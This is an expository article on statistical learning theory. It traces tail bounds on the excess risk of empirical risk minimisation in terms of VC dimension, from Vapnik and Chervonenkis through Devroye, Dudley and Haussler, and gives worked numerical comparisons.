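# How likely empirical risk minimisation is to do much worse than the best hypothesis: tail bounds in terms of VC dimension

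## The question: how often does the best rule on the sample do badly afterwards?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) learns a classifier by choosing, from a fixed collection of candidate rules, one that makes the fewest errors on a training sample. That rule need not be the best in the collection, because a worse rule can make few errors on one sample by chance. How often this happens, and how much worse the chosen rule is, depend on the sample size n and the richness of the collection. Statistical learning theory measures richness by a whole number d, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published the first general answer between 1968 and 1974. Work by Michel Talagrand and Philip Long in the 1990s led to an answer of the best possible order.

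### Risk, empirical risk and excess risk

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is the object to classify and y is its label, 0 or 1. The n training examples are independent draws from an unknown probability distribution, and fresh examples come from the same distribution. The hypothesis class H is the set of two-valued classification rules, or hypotheses, from which the learner chooses. The risk R(h) is the probability that hypothesis h misclassifies a fresh example. Computing it requires knowing the distribution, so ERM instead uses the empirical risk Rₙ(h), the fraction of training examples that h misclassifies. ERM returns a hypothesis ĥ with the smallest Rₙ. The best risk L* is the smallest risk of any hypothesis in H, and the excess risk of ĥ is R(ĥ) − L*.

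As a small example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the hypothesis with threshold t predict 1 when x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.8 when x ≥ 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. The best threshold is then 0.5, with risk L* = 0.2. Any other threshold t is wrong with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2 when x falls between t and 0.5, so its excess risk is 0.6·|t − 0.5|.

If five training examples are at 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.90, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, no threshold fits them all. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.31 or between 0.48 and 0.66 makes one error. ERM may therefore return 0.5, with no excess risk, or 0.2, with an excess risk of 0.18. The definition of ERM allows either choice, so a bound for ERM has to hold for every minimiser.

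L* may be large if H is a poor match for the problem. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi's *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* separates this approximation error (the gap between L* and the smallest risk of any classifier) from the estimation error, which is the excess risk. Most of the theory concerns the estimation error, because it has bounds that need no assumptions about the distribution, whereas without such assumptions the approximation error can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the class grows. The theory distinguishes the realizable setting, where L* = 0, from the agnostic setting, where the distribution may be anything.

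Since ĥ depends on the sample, the excess risk is a random quantity. Its tail probability at a threshold u,

P( R(ĥ) − L* > u ),

is the share of training samples, over many repetitions of the sampling, on which ERM ends up more than u worse than the best hypothesis. The aim is an upper bound on this share that holds for every distribution and involves only u, n and some measure of the size of H.

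### VC dimension

A class H shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them 0 or 1, some hypothesis in H produces that labelling. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. It is a better measure of the size of H than the number of hypotheses, which is infinite even for the class of thresholds.

Thresholds have VC dimension d = 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, depending on which side of the point it falls, but it cannot label two points a < b as 1 and 0 respectively, because any threshold that puts a on the upper side also puts b there.

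Half-planes, which predict 1 on one side of a line in the plane and 0 on the other, have d = 3. They can shatter the three corners of a triangle. A line that misses the triangle gives all three corners the same label, and each of the six other labellings singles out one corner, which a line can cut off. Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no half-plane can label that point 0 and the others 1, because any half-plane that contains the three also contains the fourth. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. If the ends of one diagonal were labelled 1 and the ends of the other 0, the point where the diagonals cross would have to lie on both sides of the line. Half-planes cannot shatter three points on a common line, but d is still 3 because the definition requires only one set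 of size d that H can shatter.

The same reasoning gives half-spaces in k dimensions a VC dimension of k + 1. The VC dimension d can be very different from the number of parameters. Bousquet and colleagues mention the rules that predict by the sign of sin(tx), which have one parameter, t, and infinite VC dimension.

We compare all the bounds that follow at VC dimension d = 10 and sample size n = 10,000. Half-spaces in nine dimensions, for example, have VC dimension 10. The ratio ν = n/d, the number of examples per unit of VC dimension, is then 1,000. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018) call this ratio fundamental in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*. The failure probability δ, the tail probability we are willing to accept, is 5 per cent unless stated otherwise. Each bound then gives a number u such that the excess risk of ERM is greater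 than u on at most one training sample in twenty.

### Excess risk is at most twice the uniform deviation

Nearly every upper bound begins by replacing the excess risk with a quantity that does not mention ERM. The uniform deviation is the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere in the class, the supremum of |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| over all h in H. Let h* be a hypothesis with risk L*. Then

R(ĥ) − L* = [R(ĥ) − Rₙ(ĥ)] + [Rₙ(ĥ) − Rₙ(h*)] + [Rₙ(h*) − R(h*)]

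≤ uniform deviation + 0 + uniform deviation.

The middle bracket is never positive, because ĥ has the smallest empirical risk in the class. If the excess risk is above u, the uniform deviation must therefore be above u/2.

The step loosens the bound. The last bracket concerns h*, which does not depend on the sample, and the gap between sample error and true error is much smaller for a single fixed hypothesis than for the worst one in the class.

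### A finite class

For one fixed hypothesis the empirical risk is an average of n independent zeros and ones with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, bounds the chance that such an average lands far from its mean:

P( |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Hoeffding's inequality is hard to improve in this generality. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), the bounds were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand added certain missing factors. With n = 10,000, the empirical risk of a fixed hypothesis is within 0.014 of its true risk on at least 95 per cent of samples.

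The word "fixed" is essential because ERM uses the sample to choose its hypothesis. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses guess by independent coin flips, so each has risk 1/2, and the sample has ten examples. Each hypothesis has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, and ERM will then return a hypothesis with no errors on the sample but a true risk of 1/2.

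The remedy is to require that every hypothesis behave well at once. If H has N members, the probability that at least one of them deviates by more than ε is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities (the union bound), which is 2N·exp(−2nε²). Putting ε = u/2 gives the first tail bound for ERM:

P( R(ĥ) − L* > u ) ≤ 2N·exp(−nu²/2).

A class with d = 10 has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members, and the class of all labellings of ten points has exactly that many. For that class, with n = 10,000 and δ = 5 per cent, the bound gives u = 0.046. Treating h* separately, as a fixed hypothesis, would lower u to 0.037.

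Bousquet and colleagues give three more reasons why the bound is loose. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance of the errors, which is small when the risk is small. The union bound adds up failure probabilities as if the hypotheses were independent, although two hypotheses that agree on almost every x will usually fail together. The supremum runs over all of H, including hypotheses so bad that ERM would rarely return them.

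### One bound in several forms

Authors state such results in different ways, and translating between them takes a line or two of algebra. To pass from the tail to a high-probability bound, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for u. With probability at least 1 − δ over training samples,

R(ĥ) − L* ≤ √( 2·ln(2N/δ) / n ).

This is the usual form in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework. With probability 1 − δ, the hypothesis is at most u worse than the best one. Solving for n instead gives a sufficient sample size, n ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ)/u². For the class of 1,024 hypotheses, about 53,000 examples are enough to bring u down to 0.02 at the 5 per cent level. Halving u takes four times as much data, but δ can be made much smaller with little increase in u. At n = 10,000, lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises u only from 0.046 to 0.054.

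The mean comes from integrating the tail, because the expectation of a non-negative random quantity equals the integral of its tail probabilities:

E[ R(ĥ) − L* ] = ∫ P( R(ĥ) − L* > u ) du, over u from 0 to 1.

The exponential bound is uninformative for small u, where it exceeds 1, so we split the integral at u₀ = √(2·ln(2N)/n), where the bound equals 1. Below u₀ the probability is at most 1, so this part contributes at most u₀. Above u₀ we use the exponential bound, and this part contributes at most 1/(nu₀). For the 1,024 hypotheses, the two parts are at most 0.039 and 0.003, so the mean excess risk is at most 0.042.

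Going from a bound on the mean back to a tail bound loses far more. A mean by itself gives only Markov's inequality, P(excess risk > u) ≤ mean/u. With a mean of 0.042, this guarantees only that the excess risk stays below 0.83 on 95 per cent of samples, where the tail bound gave 0.046. The guarantee is so weak because very different tails can have the same mean. A learner whose excess risk is always 0.01 has the same average as one whose excess risk is 0.20 on one sample in twenty and zero otherwise, but the difference may matter a good deal to somebody who can train only once.

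Antos and Lugosi (1997) make the same point about the realizable setting in *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning*. They say that the tail probabilities "completely describe" the distribution of the error, and that bounding them is the more interesting and harder problem. The upper and lower bounds they cite for the mean error of the best learner on its worst distribution differ only by a constant factor. For the tail, the factor in front of the exponential was roughly of order nᵈ in the upper bound and (nu)ᵈ in the lower bound. This gap is wide because the values of u that matter in that setting are around 1/n.

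### Where the argument breaks down

The finite-class bound contains ln N, so it gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows, even when d stays at 10. If a computer stores each half-space in nine dimensions as ten 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2⁶⁴⁰ half-spaces, and for n = 10,000 the bound gives u = 0.30 instead of 0.046. With real-valued coefficients, N is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If the hypotheses in an infinite class can be listed, one can give each hypothesis h a failure probability δ·p(h), where the weights p(h) add up to 1 and are fixed before seeing the data. Then ln(1/p(h)) replaces ln N. This method doesn't cover all the thresholds on a line or all the half-spaces, because they cannot be listed.

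For some infinite classes, even a better proof could not give a useful bound. Let H contain every function from objects to labels, let x have a continuous distribution, and let the label be a function of x. One member of H gives the correct label at each of the n training points and the wrong label everywhere else. It has empirical risk 0 and risk 1, and ERM may return it however large n is.

Thresholds are infinite in number too, yet they are harmless. A threshold errs on the examples with label 0 at or above t and on those with label 1 below t. As t moves, each of these two sets only grows or only shrinks, and for such nested families the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart found in 1990, gives the same bound 2·exp(−2nε²) as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single set. Allowing each of the two sets half of the deviation, one finds

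P( R(ĥ) − L* > u ) ≤ 4·exp(−nu²/8),

or u = 0.059 at n = 10,000. What separates thresholds from the class of all functions is how few of them a sample can tell apart. Any n distinct points on a line admit only n + 1 labellings by thresholds, against 2ⁿ by arbitrary functions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis put a count of this kind, the growth function, in the place of N.

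## Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968 to 1974: the first bound for infinite classes

In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved that empirical frequencies converge uniformly to probabilities over one infinite family of events, the half-lines {x ≤ a}. That is, with probability one, the largest gap over all a between the fraction of the sample at or below a and the probability of falling there tends to zero as the sample grows. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality later gave a rate for this convergence. Half-lines are an easy case because they are nested, unlike half-planes or half-spaces in higher dimensions.

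Vapnik and Chervonenkis came to the general problem from machine learning. Bottou (2013) recalls in *In hindsight* that learning machines were a popular subject in the 1960s at their Moscow institute, the Institute of Automation and Remote Control. Their first announcement was a 1968 note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had to fit into three pages. They wrote in the introduction that a uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". The note contains three theorems. One, stated without proof, limits the number of ways a class of events can divide up a sample. Another derives uniform convergence from that limit for any distribution. The last gives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under a given distribution.

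Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the proofs three years later in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), though they had had the results in draft since July 1966. The paper deals with events and their frequencies. For a learner, each hypothesis h corresponds to the event that h misclassifies the example. The event's probability is the risk R(h) and its frequency in the sample is the empirical risk Rₙ(h), so the largest gap between frequency and probability is the uniform deviation.

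### Counting labellings

The growth function S(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the hypotheses in H can produce on n points. The maximum is over all placements of the points, so half-planes have S(3) = 8 even though they produce only six labellings of three points on a line. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the labellings dichotomies. If H has VC dimension d, then S(n) = 2ⁿ for n ≤ d and S(n) < 2ⁿ for n > d.

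On n examples with fixed labels, two hypotheses that predict the same labels also make the same errors. H therefore produces at most S(n) different patterns of errors, and S(n) can replace the number of hypotheses.

One might expect S(n) to fall only a little short of 2ⁿ once n passes d. In fact it drops from exponential to polynomial growth, and nothing in between is possible. For n ≥ d ≥ 1,

S(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ,

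where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n.

The proof is by induction on the number of points. Let Φ(d,n) be the sum in the middle. We take any set of labellings of n points that shatters no d + 1 of them, and delete the last point from each labelling. Let a be the number of shortened labellings that come from one original labelling, and b the number that come from two, one for each label of the deleted point. The original set then has a + 2b members, which we count as (a + b) + b.

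- The a + b shortened labellings live on n − 1 points and still shatter no d + 1 of them, so there are at most Φ(d,n−1).
- The b labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter even d points. If they did, those d points together with the deleted one would form a shattered set of size d + 1. So b is at most Φ(d−1,n−1).

By Pascal's rule, C(n−1,i) + C(n−1,i−1) = C(n,i), the two limits sum to Φ(d,n). The base cases of the induction are d = 0, where no point can take both labels, and n = 0. There is only one labelling in each case.

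To prove the second inequality, we multiply the i-th term of the sum by (n/d)ᵈ⁻ⁱ, which is at least 1. The new sum is (n/d)ᵈ times part of the binomial expansion of (1 + d/n)ⁿ, and (1 + d/n)ⁿ is at most eᵈ.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this induction in 1971 to prove a slightly weaker bound, S(n) ≤ nᵏ + 1, where k is the smallest size that H cannot shatter. Since k = d + 1, the degree of their polynomial is one higher than necessary. Norbert Sauer published the bound Φ(d,n) in 1972, and Saharon Shelah published a version the same year. The result is usually named after Sauer and Shelah. According to Bottou, Sauer got the question from Paul Erdős. Sauer's paper does not attribute the conjecture to anyone. Sauer also passed on a story that Shelah had asked Micha Perles to prove the lemma, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked him again. Bottou suspects that the 1968 note and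 Richard Dudley's review of it prompted the question, but cannot establish this.

No bound smaller than Φ(d,n) holds for all classes, because an example in the 1971 paper attains it. The example is the class of half-spaces {x : ⟨x,φ⟩ ≥ 1} in d dimensions, one for each vector φ. Each sample point x defines a hyperplane in the space of the vectors φ, and two vectors on the same side of all n hyperplanes give the sample the same labels. The number of labellings is therefore the number of regions into which the hyperplanes divide the space, and n hyperplanes can divide d-dimensional space into as many as Φ(d,n) regions.

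For d = 10 and 20,000 points (the proof below needs twice the sample size), Φ(d,n) is about 3 × 10³⁶, the simpler (en/d)ᵈ is about 2 × 10³⁷, and the polynomial from 1971 is about 2 × 10⁴⁷. All three are far smaller than the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings that an unrestricted class would have, a number with more than 6,000 digits. The differences between the three matter less than they seem, because only the logarithm of the count enters the bounds.

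### The ghost sample

S(n) cannot simply replace N in the finite-class bound, because the uniform deviation involves the true risk R(h), which depends on the whole distribution. Two hypotheses that agree on all n training points have the same empirical risk but may have very different true risks.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got rid of R(h) by estimating it from a second sample of n examples, independent of the first. *Statistical Learning Theory*, a 2008 survey, uses the now common name for it, the ghost sample, and explains that nobody needs to draw it in practice. Let R′ₙ(h) be the fraction of ghost examples that h misclassifies. If n ≥ 2/ε², then

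P( sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·P( sup |Rₙ(h) − R′ₙ(h)| > ε/2 ).

Suppose the training sample is bad, meaning that some hypothesis h₀ has an empirical risk more than ε away from its risk. The choice of h₀ depends on the training sample but not on the ghost sample, so h₀ can be treated as fixed when the ghost sample is drawn. Its error rate on the ghost sample, R′ₙ(h₀), has mean R(h₀) and variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, R′ₙ(h₀) differs from R(h₀) by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(nε²), which is at most 1/2 when nε² ≥ 2. So with probability at least 1/2, R′ₙ(h₀) is within ε/2 of R(h₀). Since Rₙ(h₀) is more than ε away from R(h₀), the two error rates then differ by more than ε/2. The probability of a bad training sample is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has error rates on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2.

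Only the hypotheses' predictions on the 2n points of the two samples now matter. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) stresses that all hypotheses that agree on these points give the same difference |Rₙ(h) − R′ₙ(h)|, so the supremum over an infinite class becomes a maximum over at most S(2n) labellings.

A union bound still needs a probability for each labelling, but the labellings depend on the random points. We can solve this by fixing the 2n examples and leaving random only which sample each belongs to. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so every division into two halves is equally likely. Each labelling then has a fixed set of errors, and only their split between the halves is random. If n = 5 and a hypothesis errs on four of the ten points, all four errors fall into the same half in 12 of the 252 possible divisions, or about 5 per cent. Such uneven splits soon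 become very rare as the samples grow.

The 1971 paper averages over all (2n)! orderings of the points. It states that, for a single labelling, the two error rates differ by more than ε/2 in at most a fraction 2·exp(−nε²/8) of the orderings, and it omits the proof as "a simple but long computation". Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound more quickly. Suppose each training example is paired with a ghost example, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides whether the two swap. Then Rₙ(h) − R′ₙ(h) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, each between −1 and 1. This interval is twice as long as [0, 1], which divides Hoeffding's exponent by four. The probability that the average exceeds t in absolute value is therefore at most 2·exp(−nt²/2), which equals 2·exp(−nε²/8) when t = ε/2.

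The union bound over the S(2n) labellings multiplies this by S(2n). The result holds for every set of 2n examples, so it also holds on average over such sets. The ghost-sample inequality contributes the last factor of 2.

### The 1971 inequality and the tail of ERM

For every distribution, and for n ≥ 2/ε²,

P( sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4·S(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

The condition on n can be dropped, because for smaller n the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the bound is trivially true. The bound also needs the technical assumption that the supremum is a random variable, which can fail for strange uncountable classes but holds in the usual examples.

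If d is finite, S(2n) grows like a power of n while the exponential shrinks much faster, so the bound tends to zero fast enough that its sum over all n is finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis deduced that the uniform deviation tends to zero with probability one. Glivenko's theorem is the special case S(n) = n + 1. Their condition for a given distribution uses the number of labellings that H produces on a random sample of n points rather than on the worst one. Uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected logarithm of that number, divided by n, tends to zero.

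The excess risk of ERM is at most twice the uniform deviation, so we put ε = u/2 and obtain

P( R(ĥ) − L* > u ) ≤ 4·S(2n)·exp(−nu²/32) ≤ 4·(2en/d)ᵈ·exp(−nu²/32).

This was the first tail bound for ERM that covers infinite classes such as half-spaces and needs no assumption about the distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed the theory of learning around it in their 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition*. The book also includes a variant for deviations relative to the risk, which is stronger when L* is small.

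For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 5 per cent, we need nu²/32 to be at least

ln 4 + 10·ln(5,437) + ln 20 = 1.4 + 86.0 + 3.0 = 90.4,

which gives u = 0.54. With a thousand examples for every unit of VC dimension, the inequality guarantees only that the excess risk of ERM stays below 0.54 on 95 per cent of samples. Tossing a coin for every prediction does better without any data, since its risk is 1/2 and cannot exceed L* by more than that. Using the exact sum Φ(d,2n) lowers u only to 0.53. The original polynomial of degree d + 1 would raise it to 0.60.

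u is large partly because the bound doubles the uniform deviation. The uniform deviation is at most 0.27 here, whereas the empirical risk of h* differs from L* by little more than 0.01. Bounding the deviation of h* separately reduces u to about 0.28, but the usual statements of the bound keep the doubling, and so do the comparisons below.

The 1971 inequality is more general than the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, but it gives a looser bound for thresholds on a line. Thresholds have S(2n) = 2n + 1, so at n = 10,000 the 1971 inequality gives u = 0.21, compared with 0.059 from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

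The bound depends on n and d mainly through their ratio ν = n/d. If d grows and ν stays fixed, the term ln(4/δ) becomes negligible and u approaches √(32·ln(2eν)/ν), which is 0.52 for ν = 1,000. Even at d = 10, with the same ν, lowering the failure probability δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises u only from 0.54 to 0.55.

### How many examples are enough, and where the logarithm comes from

To find a sufficient sample size for a uniform deviation of at most ε, we need

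nε²/8 ≥ d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ).

The unknown n is on both sides. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, solve an inequality of this type for the realizable setting by replacing the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it: ln x ≤ αx + ln(1/α) − 1 for every α > 0. With x = n/d and α = ε²/16,

d·ln(2en/d) ≤ nε²/16 + d·ln(32/ε²).

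The term nε²/16 uses up half of the left-hand side of the requirement. The other half must cover what remains, so it is enough that

n ≥ (16/ε²)·( d·ln(32/ε²) + ln(4/δ) ).

The sample size is therefore of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². For an excess risk of u we again put ε = u/2. With d = 10, u = 0.1 and δ = 5 per cent, the formula gives about 633,000 examples. Solving the original inequality numerically gives 408,000, so using the straight line increases the number of examples by about half.

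For a finite class the sufficient sample size was 2·ln(2N/δ)/u², with no logarithm of 1/u. The logarithm appears here because greater accuracy requires a larger sample, and the number of labellings the union bound has to cover, S(2n), grows with the sample. In the running example, the labellings account for 86.0 of the 90.4 that the exponent has to reach. Dividing the permitted failure probability among 2 × 10³⁷ labellings leaves about 10⁻³⁹ for each.

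Sharper counting cannot remove the logarithm, since some classes do have Φ(d,2n) labellings. Improving the union bound is more promising. Bottou (2014) points out that it could be reasonably accurate for independent events of low probability. Two labellings that differ at one point out of 20,000 are far from independent, since they nearly always fail together. Grouping such near-duplicates finally removed the logarithm in the 1990s.

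### Better exponents with the same union bound

In the meantime, other authors worked on the constant in the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis has the exponent 2nε², and the 1971 inequality has nε²/8, which is sixteen times smaller. The whole difference comes from the ghost sample. Using it lowers the threshold from ε to ε/2, which divides the exponent by four, and replaces the fixed risk with a second random error rate, which divides the exponent by four again. Since u is inversely proportional to the square root of the exponent's constant, recovering the factor of sixteen would divide u by four.

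Vayatis and Azencott (1999), in *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds*, collect the successive improvements. The bound in Vapnik's 1982 book has exponent nε²/4 and a leading constant of 6 instead of 4. Not every later version was stronger. David Pollard's 1984 textbook has a proof that is easier to follow, in which he attaches random signs to the training examples so that he can drop the ghost sample. The count falls from S(2n) to S(n), but the exponent also falls, to nε²/32, and in the running example the bound guarantees nothing.

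Luc Devroye reached the exponent 2nε² first for a special family. Devroye (1977), in *A uniform bound for the deviation of empirical distribution functions*, considered the multivariate version of Glivenko's half-lines, the sets of points whose k coordinates all stay below given limits. The largest deviation over these sets is at least ε with probability at most 2e²·(2n)ᵏ·exp(−2nε²), provided that nε² ≥ k². Five years later, Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, had the same exponent for arbitrary classes:

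P( sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4·exp(4ε + 4ε²)·S(n²)·exp(−2nε²).

The n² comes from using a ghost sample much larger than the training sample, which the argument allows. If the ghost sample has n² − n examples, its error rate for a fixed hypothesis is typically within about 1/n of the true risk, so the threshold need only drop from ε to ε − 1/n, rather than to ε/2. Comparing the training sample with the ghost sample is then almost the same as comparing it with the true risk, and the factor exp(4ε + 4ε²) accounts for the small inaccuracy that remains.

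The drawback is that the union bound must now cover the labellings of n² points. The logarithm of their number is at most d·ln(en²/d), which is 171 in the running example instead of 86. But the exponent is sixteen times as large, so u still falls from 0.54 to 0.19.

Juan Parrondo and Christian Van den Broeck, writing in a physics journal in 1993, struck a different balance. They kept S(2n) and obtained the exponent nε²:

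P( sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 6·exp(2ε)·S(2n)·exp(−nε²).

The exponent is half as large as in Devroye's inequality, but the logarithm of the count is also roughly half as large. These two effects nearly cancel in the running example, so u is again 0.19. For an excess risk of 0.1, their inequality requires about 42,000 examples, while the 1971 inequality requires 408,000.

| Inequality | Bound on P(uniform deviation > ε) | u for d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 5% |
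| --- | --- | --- |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971 | 4·S(2n)·exp(−nε²/8) | 0.54 |
| Vapnik, 1982 | 6·S(2n)·exp(−nε²/4) | 0.38 |
| Devroye, 1982 | 4·exp(4ε+4ε²)·S(n²)·exp(−2nε²) | 0.19 |
| Pollard, 1984 | 8·S(n)·exp(−nε²/32) | above 1 (no guarantee) |
| Parrondo and Van den Broeck, 1993 | 6·exp(2ε)·S(2n)·exp(−nε²) | 0.19 |

A ghost sample of n² − n examples is larger than necessary. Repeating Devroye's calculation with a ghost sample thirty times the size of the training sample gives u = 0.16. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, Catoni also lets the size of the ghost sample vary, and he accounts for the variance of the errors. His numerical example has d = 10, 1,000 training examples, an empirical risk of 0.2 and a failure probability of 1 per cent. With a ghost sample the same size as the training sample, his bound on the ghost sample's error rate is 0.51. A ghost sample four times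 as large lowers the bound to 0.49. With samples of equal size and a better variance term, the bound is 0.45.

Vayatis and Azencott give 2nε² as the best exponent that a bound for all distributions can have, since it is the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality. This approach therefore leaves little room for improvement. Even if a bound had that exponent, needed a union bound over only the S(n) labellings of the training sample, and lost nothing by using a ghost sample, the running example would still give u = 0.13, nearly all of it from ln S(n).

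## Packing numbers and chaining, 1978 to 1995: why the logarithm is not needed

Suppose two hypotheses disagree on 1 per cent of all objects. With 10,000 training examples, the empirical risk of either one typically differs from its true risk by up to 0.005, but the difference between their empirical risks typically differs from its mean by only about 0.001. So if the first hypothesis has an empirical risk close to its true risk, the second almost certainly does too. The union bound ignores this and counts the failure probability of every labelling in full.

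Hypotheses that rarely err fluctuate little and so need a smaller allowance, but *Epsilon-Approximations via Chaining*, a set of lecture notes, explains that there can still be many hypotheses with many errors. For example, half-spaces in k dimensions can cut off on the order of nᵏ different subsets that each contain at least half of the n points. That many large subsets of the same n points must overlap heavily, so it is enough to give the full allowance to a few representatives and reach all the others through small corrections.

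### Packing and covering numbers

Let the distance between two labellings of the n sample points be the fraction of points on which they differ. Two hypotheses differ in their errors exactly where they differ in their predictions, so the distance between their error patterns equals the distance between their labellings.

A set of labellings is ε-separated if any two of its members are at least ε apart. The packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest ε-separated set of labellings that H produces. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of labellings from H such that every other one lies less than ε from at least one of them. The two numbers are closely related, as Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, proves:

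M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

No labelling can be less than ε away from two others that are 2ε apart, so a cover needs a separate member for each element of a 2ε-separated set, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because a largest ε-separated set is also a cover. If some labelling were at least ε away from all its members, we could add it and get a larger ε-separated set.

For thresholds on a line, packing and covering numbers can be much smaller than the growth function. Thresholds produce 10,001 labellings of 10,000 points, but at most 101 of these differ pairwise on 1 per cent of the points or more. A cover at that distance needs 51 labellings. With a million points there are 1,000,001 labellings, but the packing number at 1 per cent is still 101.

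### Dudley's bound of 1978

Dudley proved in 1978, in a paper on central limit theorems, that every class of VC dimension d behaves in this way. Its packing numbers have a bound that does not involve n:

M(ε) ≤ ( (c/ε)·ln(1/ε) )ᵈ,

where c is a constant and ε is not too close to 1. Rebeschini, in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, gives an explicit version, ((10/ε)·ln(2e/ε))ᵈ, with a short proof. Let P be an ε-separated set and draw m of the n points at random, with replacement. Two given members of P agree on all m draws with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm). There are fewer than |P|² pairs, so for m = (2/ε)·ln|P| some choice of m points tells all the members of P apart. The growth function then applies to these m points rather than to all n, and

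|P| ≤ (em/d)ᵈ = ( (2e/(dε))·ln|P| )ᵈ.

The unknown |P| appears on both sides, but the right side depends on it only through its logarithm, which is roughly d·ln(1/ε). The factor d cancels and ln(1/ε) remains.

In the running example, H produces up to about 3 × 10³³ labellings of the 10,000 training points. Rebeschini's version of the bound implies that at most about 10²⁶ of them can differ pairwise on at least a tenth of the points.

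### Haussler's improvement

David Haussler removed the logarithm from this bound in a technical report of October 1991, which became a journal article in 1995. If any two labellings in a set differ on at least k = εn points, the set has at most

e(d+1)·( 2e(n+1)/(k+2d+2) )ᵈ ≤ e(d+1)·(2e/ε)ᵈ

members. Apart from constants, Dudley's ((cn/k)·log(n/k))ᵈ becomes (cn/(k+d))ᵈ. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit falls from 10²⁶ to about 5 × 10¹⁸. The new bound also behaves sensibly at the finest scale. At k = 1 it counts all labellings and is of the form (cn/d)ᵈ, like the bound on the growth function, whereas Dudley's has a superfluous log n.

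Haussler also looks at the labellings on a random subsample, but he needs only a sizeable fraction of them to remain distinct there, rather than all of them. To show this, he uses a graph in which two labellings are joined by an edge if they differ at exactly one point. Haussler had shown with Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that this one-inclusion graph has at most d edges per labelling.

One proof takes the points in turn and, in each labelling, changes that point's label from 1 to 0 unless the resulting labelling is already in the set. Such a shift keeps the number of labellings the same, never reduces the number of edges, and never makes the set shatter any new group of points. When no further shift is possible, changing any 1 to 0 gives another labelling in the set. The points labelled 1 in any labelling then form a shattered set, so each labelling has at most d ones. Each edge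 joins a labelling to the one obtained by changing a single 1 to 0, so the number of edges is at most d times the number of labellings.

When there are few edges, labels can be predicted from the other labels. Suppose we draw a labelling at random from the set, with any probabilities, and hide its label at one point. The hidden label is uncertain only if both ways of filling it in give labellings in the set, and then an edge joins them. If the two ends of the edge have probabilities p and q, the edge contributes pq/(p+q) to the expected variance of the hidden label, which is at most the smaller of p and q. Every subset of the labellings also has at most d edges per labelling, so we can assign each edge to one of its ends without giving any labelling more than d edges. Each edge contributes at most the probability of the end it is assigned to, so the expected variances, added up over all points,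 come to at most d.

Now let P be ε-separated, and suppose we draw one of its members uniformly and look at its labels on m random points. Each label has an expected variance given the other m − 1 labels. These m variances add up to at most d, so by symmetry the expected variance of the last label is at most d/m.

The separation of P forces this variance up. Let T be the number of different patterns that the members of P show on the first m − 1 points. If T is much smaller than |P|, most members share their pattern with many others. Two members with the same pattern still differ on at least εn of the points not yet inspected, so a further random point tells them apart with probability at least ε. The variance of a quantity that is 0 or 1 equals half the probability that two independent draws of it differ. The expected variance of the last label is therefore at least (ε/2)·(1 − T/|P|), and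 combining the two limits gives

T/|P| ≥ 1 − 2d/(εm).

If m is about 2(d+1)/ε, the right-hand side is 1/(d+1), so |P| is at most (d+1)·T. The growth function limits T to (em/d)ᵈ, which gives Haussler's bound. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, his subsample has 220 points. Dudley's method would need about 1,200 points to tell 10²⁶ labellings apart.

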